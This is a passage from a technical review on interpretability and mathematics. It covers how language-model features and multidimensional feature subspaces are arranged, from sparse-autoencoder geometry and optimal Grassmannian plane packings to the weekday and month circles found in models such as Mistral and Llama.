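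An average over all entries can also be misleading. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme dictionary in which about 2.5% of the entries account for nearly all the activity, so unused entries would dominate any simple average. It also argues for measuring overlaps between decoder vectors, because encoder vectors have the separate role of determining when an entry becomes active. The choice matters because the two vectors for the same entry can differ. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that their average overlap was only about 0.8 in Gemma dictionaries, and less in Llama ones.

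Sometimes the angles contain almost no information. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used small dictionaries to sort reasoning steps into categories and abandoned overlap as a measure because the values were always near 1. A large shared component could explain this. Results also vary between runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that entries matched less well across random seeds as dictionaries grew. The choice of inner product also affects the results. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) used a different one and reported nearly perpendicular dictionary vectors for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

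### Why related features may belong together

Even perfect measurements might not reveal a good packing, because the packing problem counts all interference as harmful, while some interference can help a network. For example, if two features are always active together with the same strength x, they can share one direction, each with a squared length of 1/2. Each output then receives x/2 from its own feature and x/2 from the other, which adds up to the correct value. The pair needs one dimension and a total squared length of 1, whereas two perpendicular unit vectors would need two dimensions and a total squared length of 2.

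*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) extends this to many features. If the inputs lie in a d-dimensional subspace, a linear model can make WᵀW the projection onto that subspace and reconstruct every input exactly. Feature i contributes only ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ to its own output, so interference from the other features must supply the remaining (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ. The squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖² sum to d, so with 10,000 features in 200 dimensions they average 0.02, and interference supplies 98% of a typical feature's output.

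Real text fits such a subspace only approximately, so Prieto and colleagues trained the usual toy model on inputs that recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. With 200 dimensions, the vectors of related words formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, which penalises long vectors. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and a purely linear readout recovered the months almost perfectly. The vector for "Christmas" pointed towards those of the months it appears with, so the presence of "December" helped the model reconstruct "Christmas".

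The model could hardly reconstruct the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the real passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false positives. Moving the vectors for these words apart would have made a better packing but removed useful evidence.

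In the same study, with twelve features whose correlations ran around a circle, the ReLU model kept the circular structure when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs instead. Six mutually perpendicular pairs are the optimal code for twelve points in six dimensions. Correlated data therefore do not rule out an optimal code, but they can make another arrangement better when the model has very few dimensions.

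Co-occurrence explains less of the DINOv2 dictionary. Fel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between how often two concepts were active together and how much their vectors overlapped, and they note that the reconstruction method alone may produce some positive correlation. But the autoencoder may also hide some of the co-occurrence that made vectors similar, because it allows only eight concepts per patch and gains little from activating two nearly parallel ones together. A concept's use seems to matter as well, since the hundred concepts most important for a task such as finding object boundaries or estimating depth overlapped more than randomly chosen ones.

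Features can also be close because they never occur together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argues that entries in a vision dictionary can be closely aligned as long as the same input does not activate both. Some shapes encode quantities that a network uses in its calculations. Prieto and colleagues found a circle in a network that adds numbers as on a clock face, although no two numbers were correlated in its training data.

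Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues more broadly that a list of features, placed in any nearly perpendicular arrangement, would lose information that a model needs, such as the order of the weekdays around a circle. It also cites patterns in two-dimensional maps of feature vectors and the splitting of features in larger dictionaries. The circles are stronger evidence, because an autoencoder can create clusters and split features by itself. The month circle found by Prieto and colleagues suggests that correlations explain some of this order without a new theory, though they cannot explain the circle in the network that adds numbers.

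### Packing between unrelated groups

Vectors within a group can be close together whether or not the groups themselves are well packed. *Spectral Superposition* distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. The relationships between them may matter, as with the days of the week, or sharing may only save space, as with marine biology and abstract algebra, which rarely appear in the same text. In the paper's example of hand games and coin tosses, related features share a subspace and the two groups are perpendicular.

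A set of vectors can follow this pattern and still have high coherence. Suppose 32,000 concepts in 768 dimensions form 400 groups of 80. The 400 group centres can all be perpendicular, which is the best possible packing of 400 lines. If members of the same group overlap by 0.5, the coherence of the whole set is at least 0.5, more than twice the coherence of random directions.

The DINOv2 results only partly fit this picture. Most concept pairs overlap weakly, as expected if most pairs come from different, well-separated groups. But equal groups with perpendicular centres would spread energy fairly evenly, whereas the singular values fall sharply. Groups of very different sizes could explain this fall. To settle the question, researchers would have to define the groups by meaning or co-occurrence, because vectors from groups defined by closeness would be far apart by construction.

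Not all unrelated groups need to be far apart. Marine biology and abstract algebra can share dimensions if the context makes clear which is meant. Separation matters most between unrelated groups that often appear together, such as the topic of a text and the language it is written in.

If each group needs a plane, a 768-dimensional space has room for only 384 perpendicular groups. A model with more groups cannot keep all their planes perpendicular, so arranging the planes becomes a subspace packing problem.

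## Eighteen planes in four dimensions: how subspaces are packed

At most two planes in four dimensions can be completely perpendicular to each other, and at most 384 can be in 768 dimensions. Larger sets of planes can only be spread as far apart as possible. A set of subspaces of equal dimension arranged this way is called a Grassmannian packing. Eighteen planes in four dimensions have a provably optimal packing in which many pairs of planes share a line, so "far apart" needs a more careful definition for subspaces than for single vectors.

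### Two planes, two angles

One angle describes how two lines lie relative to each other, but two planes in four dimensions need two. *Packing Lines, Planes, etc* (Conway, Hardin and Sloane, 1996) defines these principal angles in order. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one plane and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle when each vector must be perpendicular to the one already chosen in its plane. Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles, all between 0° and 90°.

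*Constructing Packings in Grassmannian Manifolds via Alternating Projection* (Dhillon, Heath and colleagues, 2007) gives a quicker way to compute the principal angles. Let the columns of A be perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and let the columns of B do the same for the other. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. For two planes, AᵀB is a 2 × 2 matrix that maps the unit circle to an ellipse, and its singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's axes.

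Take the plane P of the first two coordinate axes, and compare it with two others:

- Q, spanned by (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2
- R, spanned by (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2

For Q, the matrix AᵀB has rows (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71). Both singular values are 0.71, so both principal angles are 45°. For R, both rows are (0.71, 0). The singular values are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0° and 90°. R and P share the line through (1, 1, 0, 0) and are otherwise perpendicular. Both matrices contain 0.71 twice and 0 twice, so the values of the overlaps between basis vectors alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

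The chordal distance δ is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles. δ² also equals k minus the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB, so δ² = 2 − 1 = 1 for both Q and R.

The tie means that a random unit vector in P keeps, on average, the same fraction of its squared length when projected onto Q or R, namely (k − δ²)/k = 1/2. Every unit vector in P keeps exactly half when projected onto Q. When projected onto R, (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 keeps everything and (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 keeps nothing. Chordal distance measures only the average leakage between subspaces, not the leakage in the worst direction.

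The spectral distance distinguishes Q from R. It is the sine of the smallest principal angle, which is 0.71 for Q and 0 for R. The largest overlap is the cosine of that angle, which is 0.71 for Q and 1 for R. For single lines, the spectral and chordal distances are equal.

Conway and colleagues also tried the geodesic distance, the square root of the sum of the squared principal angles. It changes abruptly when an angle passes 90°, which caused trouble for their optimiser, and it mostly led to less symmetric packings. The best packing can differ between the two distances even for three planes. With chordal distance, both principal angles are 60° for every pair, while with geodesic distance they are 30° and 90°.

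### Two limits on the distance

Every subspace has a projection matrix, AAᵀ, which sends each vector to the nearest point of the subspace. Let P₁ to P_N be the projection matrices of N subspaces, and let S be their sum. The trace of each one is k, so the trace of S is Nk. The squared entries of the matrix S − (Nk/d)I cannot have a negative sum, which means that

tr(S²) ≥ N²k²/d.

Expanding S² gives Nk from the N squared projections, plus tr(PᵢPⱼ) for every ordered pair of different subspaces. Each of these traces is the sum of the squared cosines of the pair's principal angles, or k − δ². Averaging over the N(N − 1) ordered pairs shows that the mean squared distance is at most k(d − k)N/(d(N − 1)). The smallest distance cannot exceed the mean, so

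smallest δ² ≤ k(d − k)N/(d(N − 1)).

This is the simplex bound. A packing reaches it only when all pairs of subspaces are equally far apart and S = (Nk/d)I. Subspaces that meet the second condition form a tight fusion frame, the counterpart of a tight frame of vectors. *Robust Dimension Reduction, Fusion Frames, and Grassmannian Packings* (2007) shows that equally distant subspaces form a tight fusion frame exactly when their distance equals the simplex bound.

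A second limit comes from treating each subspace as a point. Subtracting (k/d)I from a subspace's projection matrix leaves a symmetric matrix with trace zero. Such matrices form a space of dimension D = d(d + 1)/2 − 1. Those from k-dimensional subspaces all have squared length k(d − k)/d, so they lie on a sphere. The straight-line distance between two of them is √2 times the chordal distance between their subspaces. A Grassmannian packing is therefore a spherical code in D dimensions whose points must all come from subspaces.

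By Rankin's theorem, among more than D + 1 such points, at least two are no more than 90° apart. The smallest squared chordal distance is therefore at most k(d − k)/d, its value at 90°. This limit is called the orthoplex bound, after the figure formed by opposite pairs of points on perpendicular axes.

| Bound | Largest possible smallest δ² | Subspaces for which it can be met | Planes in four dimensions |
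|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | k(d − k)N/(d(N − 1)) | at most d(d + 1)/2 | at most 10 |
| Orthoplex | k(d − k)/d | more than d(d + 1)/2, at most (d − 1)(d + 2) | 11 to 18 |

These numbers are necessary but not sufficient for reaching the simplex bound. Ten planes in four dimensions reach the bound of 1.111, but for nine planes the bound is 1.125 and the best packing that Conway and colleagues found has 1.1231.

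The orthoplex bound also equals the average squared distance between two random subspaces, because a random projection matrix averages to (k/d)I. In a packing that reaches the bound, even the closest pair is as far apart as a typical random pair.

### The eighteen planes

For planes in four dimensions, the orthoplex bound is 2 × 2/4 = 1, and a packing of eighteen planes reaches it. Six of the planes are spanned by pairs of coordinate axes. Each of the other twelve is spanned by two vectors, found by splitting the four axes into two pairs, which can be done in three ways, and taking the sum or difference of the unit vectors in each pair. The planes Q and R above are among these.

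Each of the eighteen planes is completely perpendicular to one other, shares a line with eight and is otherwise perpendicular to them, and lies at 45° in both principal angles to the remaining eight. The squared distances are therefore 2 to the perpendicular plane and 1 to the other sixteen. As points in nine dimensions, the planes form nine opposite pairs on perpendicular axes. The projections onto the two planes in each pair add up to the identity, so the whole set is a tight fusion frame.

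The search that led to this proof began with practical requests. In 1992 an oncologist, Julian Rosenman, asked how to separate laser beams passing through a tumour, which is a problem about lines in three dimensions. A year later the statistician Dianne Cook asked about planes for the "Grand Tour", a method of viewing data with many variables by projecting it onto a sequence of planes. Conway and colleagues adapted a spherical-code program and ran it on up to about 50 planes.

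Sloane (1998), in *Packing Planes in Four Dimensions and Other Mysteries*, reports that the computer gave the planes as decimals in a random coordinate system, with no visible structure. The distances between the planes revealed that the ten-plane packing was a regular simplex and the eighteen-plane packing an orthoplex, both of which fit in nine dimensions. The team wrote a program to find the smallest dimension in which their other packings could be drawn with the correct distances, which was always D, whatever the value of k. Projection matrices explained this, and Rankin's bounds then proved that many of the computer's packings were optimal. The eighteen planes were a known configuration from nineteenth-century geometry.

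### Other packings of eighteen planes

Planes in four dimensions have another useful description. Each one corresponds to a pair of points (ℓ, r) on two ordinary spheres, with (−ℓ, −r) standing for the same plane. If the angle between two planes' left points is φ and the angle between their right points is ψ, then

δ² = 1 − cos φ cos ψ.

The principal angles are half the sum and half the difference of φ and ψ, after replacing (ℓ, r) with (−ℓ, −r) for one plane if φ + ψ exceeds 180°. The eighteen planes come from pairing every vertex of one octahedron with every vertex of another. This gives 36 pairs but only 18 planes, because (ℓ, r) and (−ℓ, −r) represent the same plane. Two octahedron vertices are 0°, 90° or 180° apart, so cos φ cos ψ is zero for any two planes that are not perpendicular.

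The optimum is far from unique. Conway and colleagues estimated that the solutions form a roughly 29-dimensional family, though they had not finished investigating it, and found that a typical member has apparently random principal angles. The distance formula gives one family of solutions, in which the three axes on the left sphere stay perpendicular and each has its own set of three perpendicular axes on the right sphere, in any orientation. Any two planes that are not perpendicular then have either perpendicular left points or perpendicular right points, so δ² is still 1. If no axis in one right-hand set is perpendicular to an axis in another, no two planes share a line, so an optimal chordal distance does not require the shared lines of the symmetric version.

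### Seventy subspaces in eight dimensions

In eight dimensions, the orthoplex bound for four-dimensional subspaces is 4 × 4/8 = 2, and at most 7 × 10 = 70 of them can reach it. Conway and colleagues found such packings after considerable effort and at first believed the series ended there.

The work continued because of a coincidence. Peter Shor, who was working on quantum computation, asked Sloane how best to investigate a certain group of 8 × 8 matrices. Sloane demonstrated the method on the symmetry group of the seventy subspaces, a group with 5,160,960 elements. Shor's group turned out to be the same one with the coordinates in a different order. In *A Family of Optimal Packings in Grassmannian Manifolds*, Shor and Sloane (1996) used this connection to construct packings of d² + d − 2 subspaces of dimension d/2 whenever d is a power of 2. These packings all reach the orthoplex bound.

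Their construction builds each packing from the one in half as many dimensions. Split the d coordinates into two halves. The new packing contains:

- the two subspaces spanned by the first half and the second half of the axes
- two subspaces for each subspace U of the smaller packing, which combine U in the first half with either U or its perpendicular complement in the second
- d²/2 subspaces of vectors (x, xM), where x fills the first half and M rearranges its coordinates and changes some signs

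For d = 8, the total number of subspaces is 2 + 2 × 18 + 32 = 70. One of them is perpendicular to the subspace spanned by the first four axes, at a squared distance of 4. Another 36 share a plane with that subspace and are otherwise perpendicular to it, and the remaining 32 have all four principal angles with it equal to 45°. Both of these groups are at a squared distance of 2.

*Maximal Orthoplectic Fusion Frames from Mutually Unbiased Bases and Block Designs* (2016) looks for further sets that fill every vertex of the orthoplex. It uses, among other things, sets of perpendicular axes like those in a Kerdock code.

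Neither construction nor computation has settled some neighbouring cases. For 40 three-dimensional subspaces in six dimensions, the orthoplex bound is 1.5, and Conway and colleagues reached a squared distance of 1.49977 at best. They could not tell whether an exact solution exists, because one way to find out would be to solve 500 equations in 360 unknowns. Sloane still listed the case as open in 1998.

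### When the largest overlap matters

By spectral distance, the symmetric packing of eighteen planes is as bad as possible, because its largest overlap is 1. A separate lower bound applies to this quantity. The largest squared cosine for a pair of subspaces is at least the average of its k squared cosines, and the argument for the simplex bound already limits that average over all pairs. Therefore

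largest squared overlap ≥ (Nk − d)/(d(N − 1)),

which is the squared Welch bound when k = 1.

Two subspaces are isoclinic if all their principal angles are equal, as with P and Q. A set of subspaces is equi-isoclinic if every pair is isoclinic with the same angle. *Radon-Hurwitz Grassmannian codes* (2024) shows that equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames are exactly the sets that meet the bound. *Harmonic Grassmannian codes* (2021) explains that these sets are also optimal by chordal distance, and that they suit the recovery of signals whose nonzero entries come in blocks. This recovery problem is closely related to the problem of features that occupy subspaces.

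They are rare, like equiangular tight frames of vectors. *Totally symmetric Grassmannian codes* (Fickus, 2024) constructs a new family by prescribing the symmetries in advance. In four real dimensions, three planes at 60° and four at 54.7° reach the bound. A limit due to Lemmens and Seidel allows at most eight planes in an equi-isoclinic set there, but they did not think eight was possible.

When no arrangement is optimal under both chordal and spectral distance, the two measures can rank arrangements in opposite orders. The table compares three sets of six planes in four dimensions. The icosahedral set, which Conway and colleagues found, pairs the twelve vertices of one icosahedron with those of another. The octahedral set uses the same left point for all six planes and the vertices of an octahedron as right points. The last set consists of two perpendicular planes, each repeated three times.

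| Six planes in four dimensions | Mean δ² | Smallest δ² | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icosahedral | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.894 |
| Octahedral | 1.2 | 1 | 0.707 |
| Two perpendicular planes, three copies each | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |

All three sets are tight fusion frames, so they spread energy evenly and have the same mean distance. The icosahedral set has the best possible chordal distance, but the octahedral set has a much lower worst overlap. As with single vectors, a tight set can still contain duplicates.

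An optimal packing also does not have to be tight. Removing one plane from the eighteen leaves seventeen whose smallest squared distance is still 1, the maximum for seventeen planes, but their projections no longer add up to a multiple of the identity.

### Computing a packing

Conway and colleagues searched for good packings by minimising the sum of 1/(δ − a) over all pairs of subspaces, where δ is the distance between the two subspaces in a pair. They set the constant a to zero at first, then moved it halfway towards the current smallest distance after every 100 optimiser steps, which gave the closest pairs more and more weight. They repeated this from several thousand random starts and from parts of other good packings, and kept the best result.

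Dhillon and colleagues used alternating projection. Their method needs a target distance and works on the matrix of overlaps between all the basis vectors, which has one k × k block for each pair of subspaces. A valid packing must satisfy two sets of conditions:

- Every diagonal block is the identity, and no other block has squared entries that sum to more than k minus the squared target distance.
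- The matrix has no negative eigenvalues, at most d positive ones, and a trace of Nk.

Each set is easy to impose by itself. For the first, the program resets the diagonal blocks and shrinks every block that is too large. For the second, it keeps only the d largest eigenvalues and shifts them by a common amount to restore the trace, setting any that become negative to zero. Each step tends to undo part of the other, so the program alternates between them, typically for 5,000 rounds. It is not guaranteed to find a matrix that satisfies both.

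The next table compares its best results for planes with the records of Conway and colleagues. The program had an advantage here because it used the record distance as its target.

| Planes | Dimensions | Best δ² from alternating projection | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.1111 | 1.1111 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.9981 | 1.0000 |
| 17 | 4 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 18 | 4 | 0.9992 | 1.0000 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.8225 | 0.9091 |
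| 10 | 5 | 1.3307 | 1.3333 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.0845 | 1.1619 |

The result for eleven planes is worse than for seventeen, even though removing any six of the seventeen planes would leave an optimal set of eleven. Dhillon and colleagues suggest that such incomplete arrangements are hard to find with this method.

Reporting only the best of several runs also hides many failures. For six lines in three dimensions, the best of ten runs found the diagonals of the icosahedron, which are 63.4° apart, but the average run reached only 59.8°. For twenty lines in five dimensions, the best run matched the record of 60°, while the average was 56.2°. A symmetric packing can still be hard to find. When the same method looked for 24 points on the sphere in four dimensions, its best result fell 1.79° short of the 24-cell, which also seems to be missing from trained toy models.

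The method did even worse when it tried to reduce the largest overlap between planes. If all the planes in a four-dimensional space's set have the same left point, both principal angles between any two planes are half the angle between their right points. Every spherical code on an ordinary sphere therefore gives a set of isoclinic planes. The last column below gives the values for sets built from the best known codes, to show how far the method fell short.

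| Planes in four dimensions | Lower bound on largest overlap | Alternating projection | Planes from the best spherical code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 0.612 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 6 | 0.632 | 0.756 | 0.707 |
| 7 | 0.645 | 0.829 | 0.778 |
| 8 | 0.655 | 0.846 | 0.794 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.860 | 0.838 |

For six or more planes, the search missed arrangements that can be built from solutions of the Tammes problem. Dhillon and colleagues had found these arrangements for up to eight planes in a separate experiment on lines in two complex dimensions, since each such line is a plane in four real dimensions. For eight or nine three-dimensional subspaces in six dimensions, every run ended with two subspaces that shared a line, even when no two subspaces shared one at the start.

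Newer programs do better but also fail on larger problems. Park, Saltijeral and Zhong (2022), in *Grassmannian packings*, minimise a smooth substitute for the largest overlap, as Vahteristo's program does for spherical codes. They work with complex lines, which again correspond to isoclinic planes in twice as many real dimensions. For 49 planes in 14 dimensions, the best of 98 random starts reached the lower bound of 0.354, while alternating projection stopped at 0.455. For 64 planes in 16 dimensions, an arrangement with a largest overlap of 0.333 is known to exist, but their program reached only 0.371 and alternating projection 0.478.

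Henry Cohn now maintains the table of records, *Grassmannian packings* (Sloane, 2023). The original search concentrated on sets of at most 55 subspaces, each of up to three dimensions, in spaces of up to 16 dimensions. A language model's activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so we can usually compare planes in a real model only with the bounds. A set that falls short of the bounds may still be the best possible.

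## Whether training rewards packed subspaces

When a network needs more planes than it can keep perpendicular, training will space them well only if doing so lowers the loss. Under squared error with a linear readout, it often doesn't, because every tight fusion frame has the same loss, even one in which several planes coincide. A readout that filters out weak signals gives these arrangements different losses, but nobody appears to have trained a network on enough multidimensional features to see which arrangement it then learns.

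### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a k-dimensional feature as a function that gives k numbers for every input on which the feature is active. Such a feature could simply be several smaller ones listed together. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits its distribution in one of two ways:

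- It is separable if the coordinates form two statistically independent groups. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- It is a mixture if part of the distribution lies in a lower-dimensional slice and the rest lies outside it. Breeds of dog are an example if each breed has its own axis and only one applies at a time.

A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible. Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also use two scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two groups of coordinates over all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band. A ring of points scores high on the first and low on the second, as an irreducible feature should, because its coordinates depend on each other at every rotation and no narrow band contains much of it.

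Their version of the superposition hypothesis describes an activation vector as a sum of a few active features, drawn from a set of many more than d. Each feature is irreducible and has its own subspace, and the overlap between unit vectors in different subspaces may not exceed some limit μ. This restricts the largest overlap between subspaces, not their chordal distance. For example, the symmetric packing of eighteen planes meets the condition only at μ = 1, where any set of subspaces would meet it.

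Engels and colleagues prove that the number of k-dimensional subspaces within the limit can grow exponentially with d, with an exponent proportional to dμ²/k². Random subspaces give a larger bound when k is large. A standard covering argument shows that at least 9⁻ᵏ exp(dμ²/16) of them can satisfy the limit, so each extra subspace dimension divides the guaranteed number by nine but leaves the growth rate in d unchanged. Engels and colleagues argue that if their bound were close to the true maximum, there would be a strong incentive to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible. Given the bound from random subspaces, that incentive is probably weaker than theirs suggests.

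### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues looked for multidimensional features by grouping the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders according to their overlaps and examining the part of each activation that a group reconstructs. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. The day, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

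The researchers tested whether the models use the circle in their activations to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the starting day or month. They then moved the activation within the circle's plane to the position of another day or month, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector, so the plane contained nearly everything about the starting day or month that the model used.

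They also moved the point to other angles and distances from the centre in Mistral, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. The circle found with the autoencoder worked almost as well in the layer where they found it. It still worked two layers earlier, where a circle fitted directly to the later layer's activations had no useful effect. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having the circles does not guarantee that a model can do this arithmetic.

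These experiments show that some features need a plane, but they give little evidence about packing. Three planes in GPT-2's 768 dimensions can all be perpendicular to one another. The search method also separates groups by overlap, so the planes it finds would tend to look well separated however the model arranges them. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable features of this kind. So nobody knows whether a language model has more planes than it can keep perpendicular.

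### Seven spokes

How a feature uses its plane affects the interference it causes. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early" on a given day shifted towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next, which suggests a continuous ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this and found seven separate states instead.

When an early-layer activation in Llama 3.1 8B was moved around the ring of weekdays at constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Moving the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for, say, a train's departure. Moving it in the direction that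 separates late from early hours, with the part along the ring removed, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Activations from ordinary web text also gathered at the seven days and left the arcs between them empty.

The main direction for clock time made an angle of 88° with the weekday plane. A random direction in the model's 4,096 dimensions would typically be about 88.7° from that plane, so the 88° angle is not evidence that training pushed the two apart.

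If the weekdays were exactly seven points, the feature would be reducible under the strict definition, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution. But for packing, seven evenly spaced points are almost equivalent to a full ring.

### What squared error rewards

The following derivation assumes N subspaces of dimension k, with projection matrices P₁ to P_N. Each feature is active independently with probability p, and when active it contributes a unit vector in a uniformly random direction within its subspace. The readout for feature j projects the activation vector onto subspace j.

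If only feature i is active, the readout for j should be zero, but its expected squared length is the average leakage from the previous section, tr(PᵢPⱼ)/k = (k − δᵢⱼ²)/k, where δᵢⱼ is the chordal distance. When several features are active, the cross terms between them average to zero because their directions are independent and no direction is favoured. The total expected squared error is therefore

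p Σᵢ≠ⱼ (k − δᵢⱼ²)/k = (p/k)(tr(S²) − Nk) ≥ pN(Nk − d)/d,

where S is the sum of the projection matrices. The last step uses the same inequality as the simplex bound and is exact only when S is a multiple of the identity. The error is thus at its minimum for every tight fusion frame, whatever the distance between its closest subspaces.

The three sets of six planes in four dimensions from the previous section illustrate this. In each set, an active feature causes an average total squared error of 2 across the other five readouts. This is true even of the set with only two distinct planes, each repeated three times, where no readout can distinguish the copies.

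If the readout can be any linear map instead of a projection, the lowest possible error is the same for every arrangement that spans the space, even one that isn't tight.

### How thresholds break the tie

If the readout sets a projection to zero when its length is below a threshold, errors depend on how the leakage varies with direction as well as on its average. A ring of ReLU outputs around a plane, all with the same negative bias, applies roughly such a threshold, because an output can become positive only if the projection's length exceeds the magnitude of the bias.

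In the octahedral set of six planes, every unit vector in one plane has a projection of length 0.707 on each of four other planes and 0 on the fifth. In the icosahedral set, the length of the projection on each of the other five planes varies between 0 and 0.894 with the vector's direction. The table gives the average squared length that passes the threshold when one feature is active, summed over the other five planes.

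| Six planes in four dimensions | No threshold | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosahedral | 2 | 1.83 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Octahedral | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two perpendicular planes, three copies each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both distinct sets can now beat the duplicates. At a threshold of 0.5, the icosahedral set does best, which is also the best packing by chordal distance. At 0.75, the octahedral set does best because its largest overlap is smaller. High thresholds also erase a feature's own signal when it is weak, a drawback not shown in the table.

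A loss that penalises rare large errors more heavily would also break the tie. If the loss uses the fourth power of the leaked length instead of the square, with no threshold, the totals are 1.0 for the octahedral set, 1.2 for the icosahedral set and 2.0 for the duplicates. For a given average leakage, this loss is lowest when every direction leaks equally, as happens with isoclinic subspaces. Equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames therefore minimise this loss wherever they exist.

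If many features were active at once, their contributions would partly average out, so the arrangement would probably matter less, as it does for single directions.

### Why opposite vectors no longer help

The toy model stores single features in opposite pairs because the ReLU removes negative interference. A feature that fills its subspace cannot benefit in this way. It produces each vector x and its opposite −x equally often, so any output that receives negative interference from x receives equal positive interference from −x. Under the assumptions above, a ReLU at zero bias removes exactly half of the average squared interference at every output of an inactive feature. This halves the error of every arrangement, so all tight fusion frames still tie.

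The seven weekday vectors are almost as bad in this respect as a full ring, even though a regular heptagon has no opposite vertices. If all seven days are equally common, positive overlaps make up 49% to 51% of the squared interference in any direction.

The benefit returns if a feature fills only an arc or a cone. Two features can occupy opposite quadrants of the same plane, which makes every overlap between them zero or negative, so neither causes positive interference in the other. Yet this is the worst possible packing by chordal distance, because the two subspaces are identical.

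Real features may leave room for a second feature in the same space. Engels and colleagues note that the radius of their circles changes along a third direction, intensity, so the overall shape is closer to a three-dimensional cone. If the cone's sides are within 45° of its axis, a second feature could fill the opposite cone without positive overlap with the first.

### Toy models with groups of features

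The closest evidence from trained networks comes from toy models. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with ten hidden dimensions on two sets of ten features each. The features in a set were always active together, but their strengths varied independently. The model learned nearly perpendicular vectors within each set. Ten such vectors span all ten dimensions, so the two sets occupy the same space rather than separate subspaces.

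The reason is that separating the subspaces gives a higher loss. Suppose each set is active with probability p, all vectors have length 1 and all biases are zero. If each feature in one set points opposite a feature in the other, the model reconstructs either set perfectly when it is active alone. Errors occur only when both sets are active, and the expected loss is (10/3)p². If each set instead has its own five dimensions, with its ten features stored as five opposite pairs, the two features in each pair are always active together. Errors then occur whenever a set is active, and the expected loss is (10/3)p, which is ten times higher at p = 0.1.

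This advantage depends on the strengths never being negative, which confines each set to a cone. If the strengths were symmetric around zero and the model were linear, the shared and separated arrangements would have the same lowest loss.

When a model has too few hidden dimensions, it can also store a group of correlated features in fewer dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained models with two hidden dimensions on three pairs of correlated features. When the pairs were active less than about 5% of the time, the models kept a separate direction for each of the six features. As the pairs became active more often, the models merged first one pair, then two, and finally all three, storing only the sum of the two features in each merged pair.

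*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) used groups of the opposite kind. Its toy model had twelve hidden dimensions and 40 features in two groups of 20. At most one feature in each group was active at a time, and the groups were independent. After training, the groups occupied two perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces, apparently leaving two dimensions unused. About 56% of inputs had an active feature in each group, so any overlap between the groups would have caused frequent errors.

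In both experiments, features that were often active together received perpendicular directions, and features that were rarely or never active together shared dimensions. Neither experiment required a trade-off between imperfect packings. The groups also don't meet the strict definition of an irreducible feature. Elhage and colleagues' sets are separable because the features' strengths are independent. Huang and Hahn compare their groups to irreducible features, but the groups resemble the dog-breed example of a mixture.

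Huang and Hahn also developed a method for finding subspaces in language models. It rotates the activation space and divides it into perpendicular blocks, choosing the rotation so that each activation has a close neighbour within every block. They tested it on known mechanisms in GPT-2 by swapping one block at a time between inputs. The effects were more concentrated in particular blocks than with any of five simpler divisions, with an average score of 0.71 against 0.56 for the next best. Because the method makes all blocks perpendicular, it cannot show how overlapping subspaces are packed.

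*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the hypothesis of Engels and colleagues as its model of the data, but it tries to recover the subspaces rather than explain their arrangement. No published experiment appears to have given a toy model more irreducible features than it can keep perpendicular. Correlations alone may not be enough to create irreducible features. When Prieto and colleagues gave their twelve circularly correlated features twelve dimensions, each feature had its own axis.

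### An objective that drives classes apart

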